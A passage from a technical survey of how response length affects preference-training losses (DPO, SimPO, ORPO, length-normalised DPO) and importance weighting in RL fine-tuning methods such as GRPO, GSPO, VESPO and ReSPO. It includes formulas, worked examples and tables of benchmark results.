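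They consider the probability ranking more important than the implicit-reward ranking, because users receive samples from the model itself. This is debatable when the responses differ in length, because a wrong ranking by total probability doesn't show that the model usually writes the worse kind of response. But accuracy by average log-probability is also close to chance, so length can't fully explain the wrong rankings.

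Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but once the model had moved far enough from the reference model, the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising.

### Splitting one comparison into many

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, change where the sum over tokens appears. DPO adds up all the log-ratios and then applies the sigmoid once. Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) divides each response into parts, applies the sigmoid to the difference between matching parts, and adds up the resulting losses:

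−Σ log σ( β S_A(i) − β S_B(i) )

Here S_A(i) is the sum of the log-ratios in part i of response A. Oi and colleagues distinguish token length, the number of tokens in a response, from feedback length, the number of separate comparisons. Ordinary DPO has a feedback length of 1, however long the responses are.

One version of ADPO uses parts with a fixed number of tokens and pads the shorter response. Another divides both responses into the same number of parts, so each part of a 400-token response has about twice as many tokens as the matching part of a 200-token response. The second version doesn't remove the length effect. At the start of training, all the weights are 0.5 and the gradients of the parts add up to DPO's gradient.

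The methods' weights diverge as the margin grows. With a total margin of 1.2, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.23. If the same margin is spread evenly over 256 parts, each part has a margin of about 0.005 and a weight of almost 0.5. ADPO therefore keeps training strongly on pairs that DPO would already down-weight as mostly learned.

With 256 parts, ADPO beat DPO on mathematics for all four models that Oi and colleagues tested, by 1.1 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 3 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 40.3 per cent with DPO, 41.0 per cent with two-part ADPO and 45.8 per cent with 128-part ADPO. Finer division helped, but a DPO run with a much smaller β and a correspondingly larger learning rate would also keep its weights near 0.5 for longer. Comparing ADPO with such a run would show how much of the gain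 comes from the division itself.

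## Averaging log-probability over tokens in preference training, 2024–2026

R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO made fairly elaborate corrections to DPO's sum over tokens. A simpler remedy is to divide each response's score by its number of tokens. SimPO and ORPO average the log-probability under the model being trained, so they need no reference model. Length-normalised DPO averages the log-ratio between the model being trained and a reference model. People often call both approaches "length normalisation", but the two scores behave differently as early as the first step of training.

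### The SimPO loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by β times its average log-probability. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, their loss is

−log σ( (β/|A|) log π(A | x) − (β/|B|) log π(B | x) − γ )

RRHF compared responses by average log-probability before SimPO did. SimPO puts these averages into the Bradley–Terry rule and adds a positive margin γ. A pair's weight in the gradient stays above 0.5 until the preferred response's score exceeds the other's by γ.

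Meng and colleagues first considered using the total log-probability as the score, but rejected it because longer responses tend to have lower totals. When people preferred the longer response, training would have to inflate the probabilities of its tokens to raise its total above that of the shorter one, and they expected this to produce degenerate text.

SimPO also drops the reference model, for two reasons. First, SimPO ran about 20 per cent faster than a standard implementation of DPO in the paper's tests and used about 10 per cent less memory. Second, DPO's implicit reward doesn't match the average log-probability, termed the generation metric in the paper. Among the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

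The mismatch is real, but generation uses average log-probability only in beam search with division by length. Meng and colleagues evaluated their own models by sampling responses on one benchmark and taking the most probable token at each step on another. Neither method computes an average over the response.

### The length-controlled win rate

Their main measure is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for the judge's bias towards longer responses by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In this regression, the log-odds that the tested model wins are the sum of terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two responses. The length-controlled win rate is the average win probability that the regression predicts with the length term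 set to zero.

Suppose the terms for model and difficulty add up to −1.0 on some instruction, and the length term adds 0.5 because the model's response is longer. The predicted win rate is then σ(−0.5), or 38 per cent. Without the length term it is σ(−1.0), or 27 per cent.

This estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the judge's own. Because response lengths were not assigned at random, the length term can also include the effect of useful content that comes with length.

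### SimPO compared with DPO

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the "Base" settings, they fine-tuned a base model on example conversations, then trained it on the pairs in UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" settings, they started from the developers' instruction-tuned model, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a separate ranking model to pick the best and worst as a pair. The last two columns give average response length on AlpacaEval 2 as a multiple of the length before preference training.

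| Setting | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, SimPO | Raw win rate, DPO | Raw win rate, SimPO | Length, DPO | Length, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 24.9% | 34.8% | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.5% | 20.3% | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 37.9% | 40.5% | 0.98 | 0.95 |

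SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in all four settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. The reported standard deviations for the raw win rates are between 1.0 and 1.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences.

The Mistral-Base model's responses doubled in length under SimPO, and SimPO's responses were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings. These results don't fit Meng and colleagues' statement that SimPO doesn't significantly increase response length, though the statement holds for Llama-3-Instruct. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, SimPO's length-controlled win rate is lower than its raw win rate, although Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO exploits length very little because the length-controlled rate is consistently higher.

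SimPO's developers later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment, using a stronger reward model to choose the preference pairs. DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5 per cent, but SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate, 53.7 to 48.2 per cent, because its responses were about 11 per cent shorter.

### What the division by length contributes

Meng and colleagues also trained the two Mistral models without SimPO's division by length and, in separate runs, with γ set to zero. The figures are length-controlled win rates.

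| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| Without division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| Without the margin (γ = 0) | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Removing the division by the number of tokens hurt performance the most and led the models to produce long, repetitive text. Responses from the Mistral-Base model became about 26 per cent longer on AlpacaEval 2. Responses from the Mistral-Instruct model became 6 per cent shorter on AlpacaEval 2 but 26 per cent longer on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

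The model trained without dividing by length also learned little from pairs in which the preferred response was shorter, and it usually gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability per token. This is expected from saturation, since the shorter response already has the higher total log-probability.

Removing the division by length also multiplies the score of a 300-token response by 300 unless β falls to match, and this change of scale could cause part of the damage. A comparison with CPO, another 2024 method, avoids this problem because CPO uses total log-probabilities with a β between 0.01 and 0.1. CPO also adds a term that trains the model to imitate preferred responses. Its length-controlled win rate was below DPO's in all four settings, and in three of them its responses were 19 to 48 per cent longer than SimPO's. Total log-probabilities without a reference model therefore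 seem to work badly even at a suitable scale.

Most of SimPO's lead over DPO in the Mistral-Base setting also depended on the margin, γ. Without the margin, SimPO was only 1.7 points ahead.

### ORPO

ORPO, also from 2024, uses average log-probability in a different formula. It defines

p̄(y) = exp( (1/|y|) log π(y | x) )

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its loss is

−log p̄(A) − λ log σ( log [p̄(A) / (1 − p̄(A))] − log [p̄(B) / (1 − p̄(B))] )

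where λ is a constant. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred response. The second applies the Bradley–Terry rule to the logarithm of the odds, p̄ divided by 1 − p̄.

Using odds instead of probabilities matters only because p̄ is a per-token average. The total probability P of a long response is so close to zero that 1 − P is practically 1, so the log-odds would be practically equal to the log-probability. With averages of −0.5 and −0.6 nats per token, p̄ is 0.61 and 0.55, and the log-odds differ by 0.24 instead of 0.1. The same difference in average log-probability produces a larger difference in log-odds when both responses are easier to predict.

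In Meng and colleagues' comparison, ORPO had length-controlled win rates of 14.7 and 24.5 per cent in the two Mistral settings and 12.2 and 28.5 per cent in the two Llama settings. All four were lower than DPO's, so averaging log-probabilities isn't enough to beat DPO.

### Length-normalised DPO

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the response's length:

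−log σ( (β/|A|) log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − (β/|B|) log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] )

An invented pair of responses shows how this differs from SimPO. The preferred response has 200 tokens, and training has raised its average log-probability from −0.60 to −0.58. The rejected response has 400 tokens, and its average has fallen from −0.50 to −0.52.

| Method | Score of preferred | Score of rejected | Difference |
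|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| SimPO, β = 2, before subtracting γ | −1.16 | −1.04 | −0.12 |

Both versions of DPO rank the pair correctly because they measure only the change in log-probability since the start of training. SimPO ranks it wrongly because the rejected response was already easier to predict before training.

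The Allen Institute for AI used length-normalised DPO for Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models released in 2024. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) use it with β = 5 to train the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on that model's official preference data, and use ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 to train a small Llama model on UltraFeedback. The two runs differ in both model and data, so they don't show which loss is better.

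*Limite 1B*, the technical report on a small model for mathematics, credits the method to Kian Ahrabian and colleagues and also sets β to 5. Its developers trained on mathematics pairs released with OLMo 3, in which a 32-billion-parameter model generated the preferred solution and a 0.6-billion-parameter model generated the rejected one. They averaged the log-ratios so that differences in length would not affect the reward.

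Their results suggest that averaging doesn't stop responses from getting longer. They compared the model's accuracy before and after this stage on seven mathematics benchmarks. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, accuracy rose on three and fell on four. With about 128,000 tokens, it rose on all seven. On one of them, BeyondAIME, doubling the limit added about 2 points before the stage and about 14 after it. The most likely explanation is that many more solutions no longer fitted into 64,000 tokens, though the software settings also differed between the two tests.

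Meng and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of ordinary and length-normalised DPO, with the same starting models and data.

| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, length-controlled win rate | 15.1% | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct, length-controlled win rate | 26.8% | 21.7% | 32.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 16.3% | 15.6% | 21.0% |

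Averaging log-probability over tokens brought DPO almost level with SimPO in the Mistral-Base setting but hurt it in the Mistral-Instruct setting. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the data, since preferred responses are noticeably longer than rejected ones in the Mistral-Base data but similar in length in the Mistral-Instruct data.

That explains why averaging didn't help in the second setting, but not why performance fell by 5 points. If both responses in a pair have T tokens, dividing their log-probabilities by length is the same as running ordinary DPO with β/T in place of β. The drop may therefore be due to an unsuitable value of β/T.

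### Why β has to rise

The earlier worked example assumed that the surprisal of a token has a standard deviation of 1 nat. For two responses of 300 tokens, the difference in total log-probability then has a standard deviation of 24.5 nats, and the difference in average log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.08 nats per token. For two responses of T tokens, these standard deviations are √(2T) and √(2/T), so averaging makes the typical difference shrink with length instead of growing.

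The opposite problem therefore replaces saturation. The table gives the Bradley–Terry probability for a pair whose difference is one standard deviation.

| Score | Score difference | Predicted preference for the more probable response |
|---|---|---|
| Total, β = 1 | 24.5 | almost 100% |
| Average, β = 1 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Average, β = 2 | 0.16 | 54% |
| Average, β = 10 | 0.82 | 69% |

With β = 1, the rule treats nearly every pair as a tie. The model would have to change its average log-probabilities a lot to fit even a moderate preference. SimPO therefore uses a β of 2 to 2.5, and 10 in the later Llama experiment, whereas DPO typically uses 0.01 to 0.1.

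The margin γ increases the required change. In the Mistral-Base setting, β is 2.0 and γ is 1.6, so meeting the margin requires the preferred response's average log-probability to exceed the other's by 0.8 nats per token, about ten times the typical initial gap. For two 300-token responses, this is a difference of 240 nats in total log-probability, or a probability ratio of about 10¹⁰⁴. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, where β is 2.5 and γ is 0.3, the required difference is 0.12 nats per token. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ improved the win rate up to a point and then lowered it, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell.

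Length-normalised DPO multiplies each token's log-ratio by β/|y|, where |y| is the response's length in tokens. Applying a β of 5 to the average log-ratio therefore matches applying a β of 0.1 to the sum only for responses of 50 tokens.

| Tokens in the response | Multiplier per token at β = 5 | Relative to DPO at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 times as large |
| 50 | 0.1 | equal |
| 300 | 0.017 | one sixth |
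| 5,000 | 0.001 | one hundredth |

The gradient has the same factor of 1/|y| in both SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Meng and colleagues present this as an advantage, because long responses dominate the gradient in ordinary DPO. Under DPO, a 400-token response contributes between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a 200-token one, depending on how closely the gradients of individual tokens align. Averaging halves this ratio to between 0.7 and 1, so it can reverse the imbalance.

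The smaller multiplier also lets the probabilities of long responses move further from those of the reference model. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer A to B, and both have T tokens. A model that fits this preference exactly changes the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's by (T/β) × log(0.55/0.45), relative to the reference model. At 50 tokens and β = 5, the ratio grows by a factor of 7.4, as it does in ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. At 300 tokens, it grows by a factor of about 170,000. Real training usually stops well short of an exact fit, but the reference model still constrains long responses less than short ones.

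### Later tokens are easier to predict

Surprisal per token usually falls as a response goes on, so longer responses tend to have a higher average log-probability. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and average log-probability on held-out responses. It was 0.34 under the SimPO model, about the same as under the model before preference training, compared with 0.59 under the DPO model and 0.82 under the model trained without dividing by length. SimPO therefore didn't strengthen the correlation, but it didn't remove it either.

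Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that averaging log-probability over tokens creates a new shortcut, in which a model lowers the score of rejected responses by ending them early, without learning what is wrong with them. Their argument relies on the conjecture that the average surprisal of some coherent responses falls as they get longer. As evidence, they plot average surprisal against length on UltraFeedback for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and it falls for both models.

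The conjecture is modest, since it requires only that some such responses exist. The plot compares different responses of different lengths, so it doesn't show what happens when a single response gets longer. The shortcut is harder to accept, because offline training uses a fixed set of pairs and the model can't shorten a rejected response. Training changes only the probabilities of its tokens. An incentive to stop early would have to arise indirectly, and the falling curves don't show that it does.

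The same trend affects SimPO more directly. If the longer response's average log-probability per token is 0.1 nats higher and β is 2, the score difference is 0.2. Ignoring γ, the pair's weight starts at 0.45 if people preferred the longer response and 0.55 if they preferred the shorter one. This pushes the model mildly towards short responses, whereas training on total log-probabilities pushes it strongly towards long ones.

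Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to penalise early end tokens. For every response, they add

λ × P(end token at position |y|) × max(0, target length − |y|)

to the loss, where λ is a constant and the target is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. If the longest response has 300 tokens, one that ends after 100 tokens has a penalty of 200λ times the probability of its end token. The penalty covers preferred responses too, so it also discourages the model from stopping after a good short answer.

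The reported win rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 is 60.3 per cent raw and 52.2 per cent after controlling for length. The gap of 8 points suggests that length contributed noticeably to the raw figure. Because the method also compares whole sets of responses instead of pairs, these figures don't isolate the effect of the end-token penalty.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to length-normalised DPO. If a token is easy to predict for both the trained model and the reference model, its log-probabilities under the two models cancel in the log-ratio, so a long response has no initial advantage.

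### Padding

As in machine translation, predictable text raises the average log-probability. Adding 100 tokens of stock phrases at −0.1 nats each to a response of 100 tokens at −0.5 nats each raises its SimPO score by 0.4 when β = 2, without making the response any better.

Averaging log-probability over tokens doesn't directly reward padding during offline training, because the model can't pad the responses in a fixed dataset. Padding matters more when a system ranks new responses by average log-probability, as some methods for selecting training data do.

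Padding affects length-normalised DPO differently, by pulling the average log-ratio towards zero. A token with a probability of 0.999 under both the policy and the reference model has a log-ratio near zero and can't gain more than about 0.001 nats. If training raises the log-probability of 50 informative tokens by 0.1 nats each, the average log-ratio is 0.1. Adding 150 predictable tokens whose log-probabilities hardly change reduces the average to 0.025. Padding therefore lowers the score of a response that training has made more probable and raises the score of one that training has made less probable.

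### An average isn't the logarithm of a probability

The exponentials of average log-probabilities don't add up to 1 over all responses. At 0.5 nats per token, a typical 300-token response has a geometric mean token probability of 0.61, and there are about e¹⁵⁰ such responses. The standard derivations of preference losses don't lead to average log-probabilities.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive part of SimPO from an established objective. In place of DPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, they start with a bonus for entropy:

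E[r(x, y)] + α × entropy of π

The same steps as in DPO's derivation then give

P(A preferred to B) = σ( α log π(A | x) − α log π(B | x) )

This formula contains total log-probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün state that SimPO's division by length and its margin are practical fixes that don't follow from the derivation. The theory therefore supports a loss without the division, but that loss did much worse in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

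Length-normalised DPO has the same gap, since DPO's derivation produces a sum of log-ratios rather than an average. One reply is that a theorem by Dumoulin and colleagues also covers averaged scores, though only under the strict conditions described earlier.

### Training without a reference model

SimPO has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Çağatan and Akgün tested how much this matters in online training, where the model keeps generating new responses and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. One version of the reward included the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the other had an entropy bonus divided by response length.

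With the reference model, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, all three models overoptimised at that rate, earning more reward while their summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point at any strength of the bonus, even with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. For the smallest model, stable training worked about as well without the entropy bonus, so the improvement came from the low learning rate.

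They argue that the reference penalty grows as the model drifts, which pulls the model back, while the entropy bonus grows as responses become less probable, which rewards further drift. They ran each configuration only once, on one task, so the odd result for the middle-sized model could be partly due to chance.

SimPO itself trains offline and works in that setting. Meng and colleagues attribute this to small learning rates and varied data, and found that the trained model stayed reasonably close to its starting point. Çağatan and Akgün add that SimPO's fixed margin may do much of what the reference model does. During DPO training of Pythia 1B, the difference between the reference log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses stayed within a fairly narrow range. But they plotted batch averages, in which large positive and negative differences cancel. The differences for individual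 pairs could vary far more, and a fixed margin can't reproduce that variation.

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model, so this objection applies only in the weaker sense that the model's restraint loosens as responses get longer. ORPO has no reference model, but its imitation term partly fills that role. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO in the later Llama experiment, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.7 to 64.1 per cent, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4 per cent. A reference model doesn't reliably protect mathematical ability. In the original Llama-3-Instruct setting, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.7 per cent to 49.8 with DPO, which has a reference model, and to 50.7 with SimPO.

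## Comparing weighted samples in reinforcement learning, 2025–2026

Preference training mostly uses pairs of responses collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses during training and learns from their rewards. Many of these responses come from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for this exactly, each response is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. This ratio is a product over the response's tokens, so it can grow or shrink exponentially with length.

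### Why older samples need weights

Generating responses is slow, so developers often sample a large batch, split it into several parts and update the model after each part. By the last update, the responses come from a model that is several steps out of date. Write π for the current model and π_old for the model that generated the responses. The policy ratio

W = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

is the weight that corrects the mismatch, a method called importance sampling. Suppose the old model gives a correct response with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.8, while the current model gives each with probability 0.4 and 0.6. In 1,000 old samples, about 200 are correct. Weighting these by 2 and the other 800 by 0.75 gives totals of 400 and 600, as if the samples had come from the current model. DPO's policy ratio has a fixed reference model in the denominator, whereas here the denominator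 is a recent version of the model itself.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Each response's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The advantages depend only on the rewards, so a long response doesn't get a lower advantage for being improbable.

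### How the weight compounds

The weight W is the product of the ratios for the individual tokens:

r_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

If the logarithm of this ratio averages 0.01, so that tokens are on average about 1 per cent more probable than before, W is about 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 22,000 for a 1,000-token response.

The average weight over samples from the old model is always 1, so among long responses a few very large weights offset many tiny ones. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the token ratios are independent and each has variance δ, the variance of W over T tokens is (1 + δ)^T − 1. The table uses δ = 0.001, so token ratios typically differ from 1 by about 3 per cent. The third column divides the number of samples by one plus the variance, a common estimate of how many unweighted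 samples would be equally informative.

| Tokens | Variance of W | Equivalent size of a batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 21,900 | less than 1 |

### Token ratios, the full product and the root

Three ways of weighting a token's gradient are

- its own ratio: r_t (GRPO)
- the full product: W
- the root of the product: W^(1/|y|) (GSPO)

GRPO's weight has low variance, but it doesn't account for how likely the current model was to write the preceding tokens. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all the ratios are close to 1, W is roughly 1 plus the sum of r_t − 1 over all tokens. Exact weighting therefore multiplies each token's gradient by a factor that includes the changes at all positions, while GRPO includes only the change at that token's own position. GRPO's approximation is reasonable for short responses and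 small updates.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), introduced in 2025, gives every token in a response the same weight, because the reward also applies to the whole response. *Rethinking GSPO* (Liu, 2025) lists the developers' practical reasons for taking the nth root of the probability ratio for an n-token response. The root avoids numerical problems with tiny probabilities, reduces variance, and lets one set of limits apply to responses of any length. Its logarithm is the average log-ratio per token, which length-normalised DPO uses as a score.

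Both methods also limit, or clip, the weights. For a weight w, the objective contains

min( w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip function moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. A response or token with a positive advantage stops affecting training once its weight exceeds 1 + ε. One with a negative advantage stops once its weight falls below 1 − ε. Shen and colleagues ran GRPO with limits of 0.2 below and 0.28 above, and GSPO with limits of 0.0003 and 0.0004.

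GSPO's limits apply to the root of the full product, so they are looser than they look. For 1,000 tokens they allow a full product between 0.74 and 1.49, and for 10,000 tokens between about 0.05 and 55. Inside the limits the weight is always almost exactly 1, so GSPO mostly determines whether a response is used and hardly adjusts how much it counts.

### The case against the root

In the earlier example, the responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens have exact weights of 2.7 and 22,000, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01. Shen and colleagues object that this treats a response whose probability has changed moderately like one whose probability has changed enormously. (With GSPO's usual limits, both would drop out of training if they were correct. If they were wrong, both would stay in with a weight of 1.01.)

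The correction also weakens as responses get longer. Weighting by the root is equivalent, apart from a constant, to sampling T-token responses with probability proportional to

π_old(y | x)^(1 − 1/T) × π(y | x)^(1/T)

The current model's exponent is 0.01 at 100 tokens and 0.001 at 1,000, so the weighted samples still follow the old model almost exactly. In *ReSPO*, Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) also object to an exponent that depends on length.

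Defenders of the root reply that the exact weight has too much variance to use. A response with a weight of 22,000 would dominate its batch. The root is indeed not a correct importance weight, but a biased weight with little noise can still give better updates than an unbiased one with a lot of noise. How much the bias harms the updates depends on how much the model has changed since it generated the responses.

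### How much variance the root removes

If the token log-ratios are independent, the variance of the root's logarithm equals the variance for one token divided by the number of tokens in the response. Liu tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with GSPO for 1,140 steps. Responses averaged 817 tokens, so the variance should have been 1/817, or 0.00122, of the token-level value.

Liu's introduction reports a 3.1-fold deviation from this prediction, but the results section gives an observed fraction of 0.00436, which is 3.6 times the prediction. The two variances printed beside that fraction (6.80 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.14 × 10⁻⁴) imply a 6.8-fold deviation. By any of these figures, the root removes more than 99 per cent of the token-level variance.

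Liu attributes most of the gap to a correlation of about 0.003 between tokens. If every pair of tokens had this correlation, the variance at 817 tokens would be 1 + 816 × 0.003, or about 3.4, times the prediction. At greater lengths, the variance would stop falling in proportion to 1/length and level off at 0.3 per cent of the token-level variance. A fraction measured at one average length can't show how variance changes with length, so the results don't confirm the 1/length rule, although Liu takes them as confirmation. Every batch also reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, so the true average length was probably higher and the gap wider.

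### GSPO compared with GRPO

GSPO's developers reported more stable training than with GRPO, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. A small update can change which components process a token, and this can sharply change the token's probability. According to Chen and colleagues, GSPO trained such models without routing replay, a technique that reuses the choice of components made during generation.

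Several later papers used GRPO and GSPO as baselines for new methods, so the researchers had little reason to favour either. Two of these papers are *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026). The table gives average accuracy on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

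| Experiment | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 54.6% | 55.5% |
| Shen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 26.8% | 26.7% |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | 49.0% | 49.7% |
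| Lai-Dang and Shin, Qwen3-1.7B | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.0% | 43.6% |

GSPO usually leads, but mostly by about 2 points or less. Its lead also depends on how old the samples are. Shen and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch of samples on the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. GSPO led by 2 to 7 points with 4, 8 or 16 updates, then trailed by 2.4 points with 32 and by 1.0 with 64. In Chen and colleagues' runs on the same base model, GSPO led slightly with 8 and 16 updates and trailed by 3 points with 32. This pattern would be expected if the root corrects too little once the model has changed a lot, though two sets of runs are limited evidence.

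### Multiplying only the ratios so far

Zhang and colleagues weight the token at position t by the product of the ratios up to that position:

r_1 × r_2 × … × r_t

The ratios of later tokens have an expected product of 1, whatever came before, so if a token's advantage depends only on the text up to that token, including the later ratios adds noise without correcting anything. The cumulative weight, which omits them, is then unbiased and has a lower variance than the full product. The reduction is greatest at early tokens.

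In practice, CTPO gives every token the advantage of the whole response, as GRPO does. That advantage depends on the later tokens, so the proof doesn't cover the tested version. Leaving out the later tokens' ratios amounts to judging each token by how the old model would have finished the response.

The weight can still become extreme near the end of a long response. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of its logarithm grew roughly with the square root of position, so they widened the clipping limits at the same rate. The upper limit at token t is e^(0.05√t), which is 1.05 at the first token, 1.6 at the 100th and 4.9 at the 1,000th. If the log-ratio is 0.01 at every token, the logarithm of the weight grows in direct proportion to position, and the weight passes the limit after 25 tokens.

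CTPO's developers compared it with GSPO and GRPO by training Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python code and testing them on four competitions. CTPO averaged 51.4 per cent with the 4-billion-parameter model and 58.8 per cent with the 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 47.7 and 55.5 per cent for GSPO. With the larger model, CTPO scored below GSPO on one competition and below GRPO on another. With fixed clipping limits, CTPO averaged 55.7 per cent on the larger model, almost the same as GSPO, so nearly all of its lead over GSPO at this size came from the clipping rule.

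### Soft weighting of the full product

VESPO, Shen and colleagues' method, keeps the full product but replaces clipping with a smooth function:

W^a × exp(b(1 − W))

Here a = 2 and b = 3 for positive advantages, and a = 3 and b = 2 for negative ones. They derived the general form by looking for a distribution close to the old model, shifted towards the current one, with a limit on the average weight. The function equals 1 when the model hasn't changed and never exceeds about 1.24.

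ReSPO, from Chen and colleagues, changes VESPO's function because it gives almost no weight to correct responses that have become improbable. Long responses are especially likely to become improbable, since small changes add up over more tokens. For positive advantages, ReSPO uses ((1 + W)/2) × exp(1 − W), which stays positive as W approaches zero. For negative advantages, it uses √W × exp(2(1 − √W)).

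The table applies these formulas to responses whose log-ratio averages 0.01 or −0.01 per token. GSPO's weights are before clipping.

| | 1,000 tokens at −0.01 | 100 tokens at −0.01 | 100 tokens at 0.01 | 1,000 tokens at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 0.000045 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| GSPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| VESPO, positive advantage | almost 0 | 0.90 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
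| ReSPO, positive advantage | 1.36 | 1.29 | 0.33 | almost 0 |
| VESPO, negative advantage | almost 0 | 0.18 | 0.65 | almost 0 |
| ReSPO, negative advantage | 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.45 | almost 0 |

VESPO treats the two lengths differently, but it doesn't restore the exact correction. It discards the long response that should have had a weight of 22,000. ReSPO reverses importance weighting for correct responses, giving them more weight as the current model becomes less likely to produce them. Both methods are better understood as rules about which old samples to learn from than as estimates of the exact weight.

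Shen and colleagues reported VESPO's largest gain on the 30-billion-parameter model. With 8 updates per batch, VESPO averaged 70.0 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.1 for GSPO. With 64 updates, VESPO averaged 61.8 and GSPO 47.6. On code, VESPO averaged 63.0 per cent, compared with 60.9 for GRPO and 59.7 for GSPO. They chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which tends to inflate the scores.

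The VESPO paper also tests its function on length-normalised weights. Dividing by length made training collapse at around step 350, and dividing by the square root of length made it unstable. This is weaker evidence against GSPO than it seems, because normalised weights stay so close to 1 that VESPO's function hardly suppresses anything, and the tested version lacked GSPO's narrow clipping limits.

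Chen and colleagues' experiments include a rerun of VESPO by another team. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and updates per batch | GSPO | VESPO | ReSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8 | 29.6% | 35.3% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 32 | 29.0% | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, 8 | 49.7% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, 32 | 46.2% | 49.3% | 51.2% |

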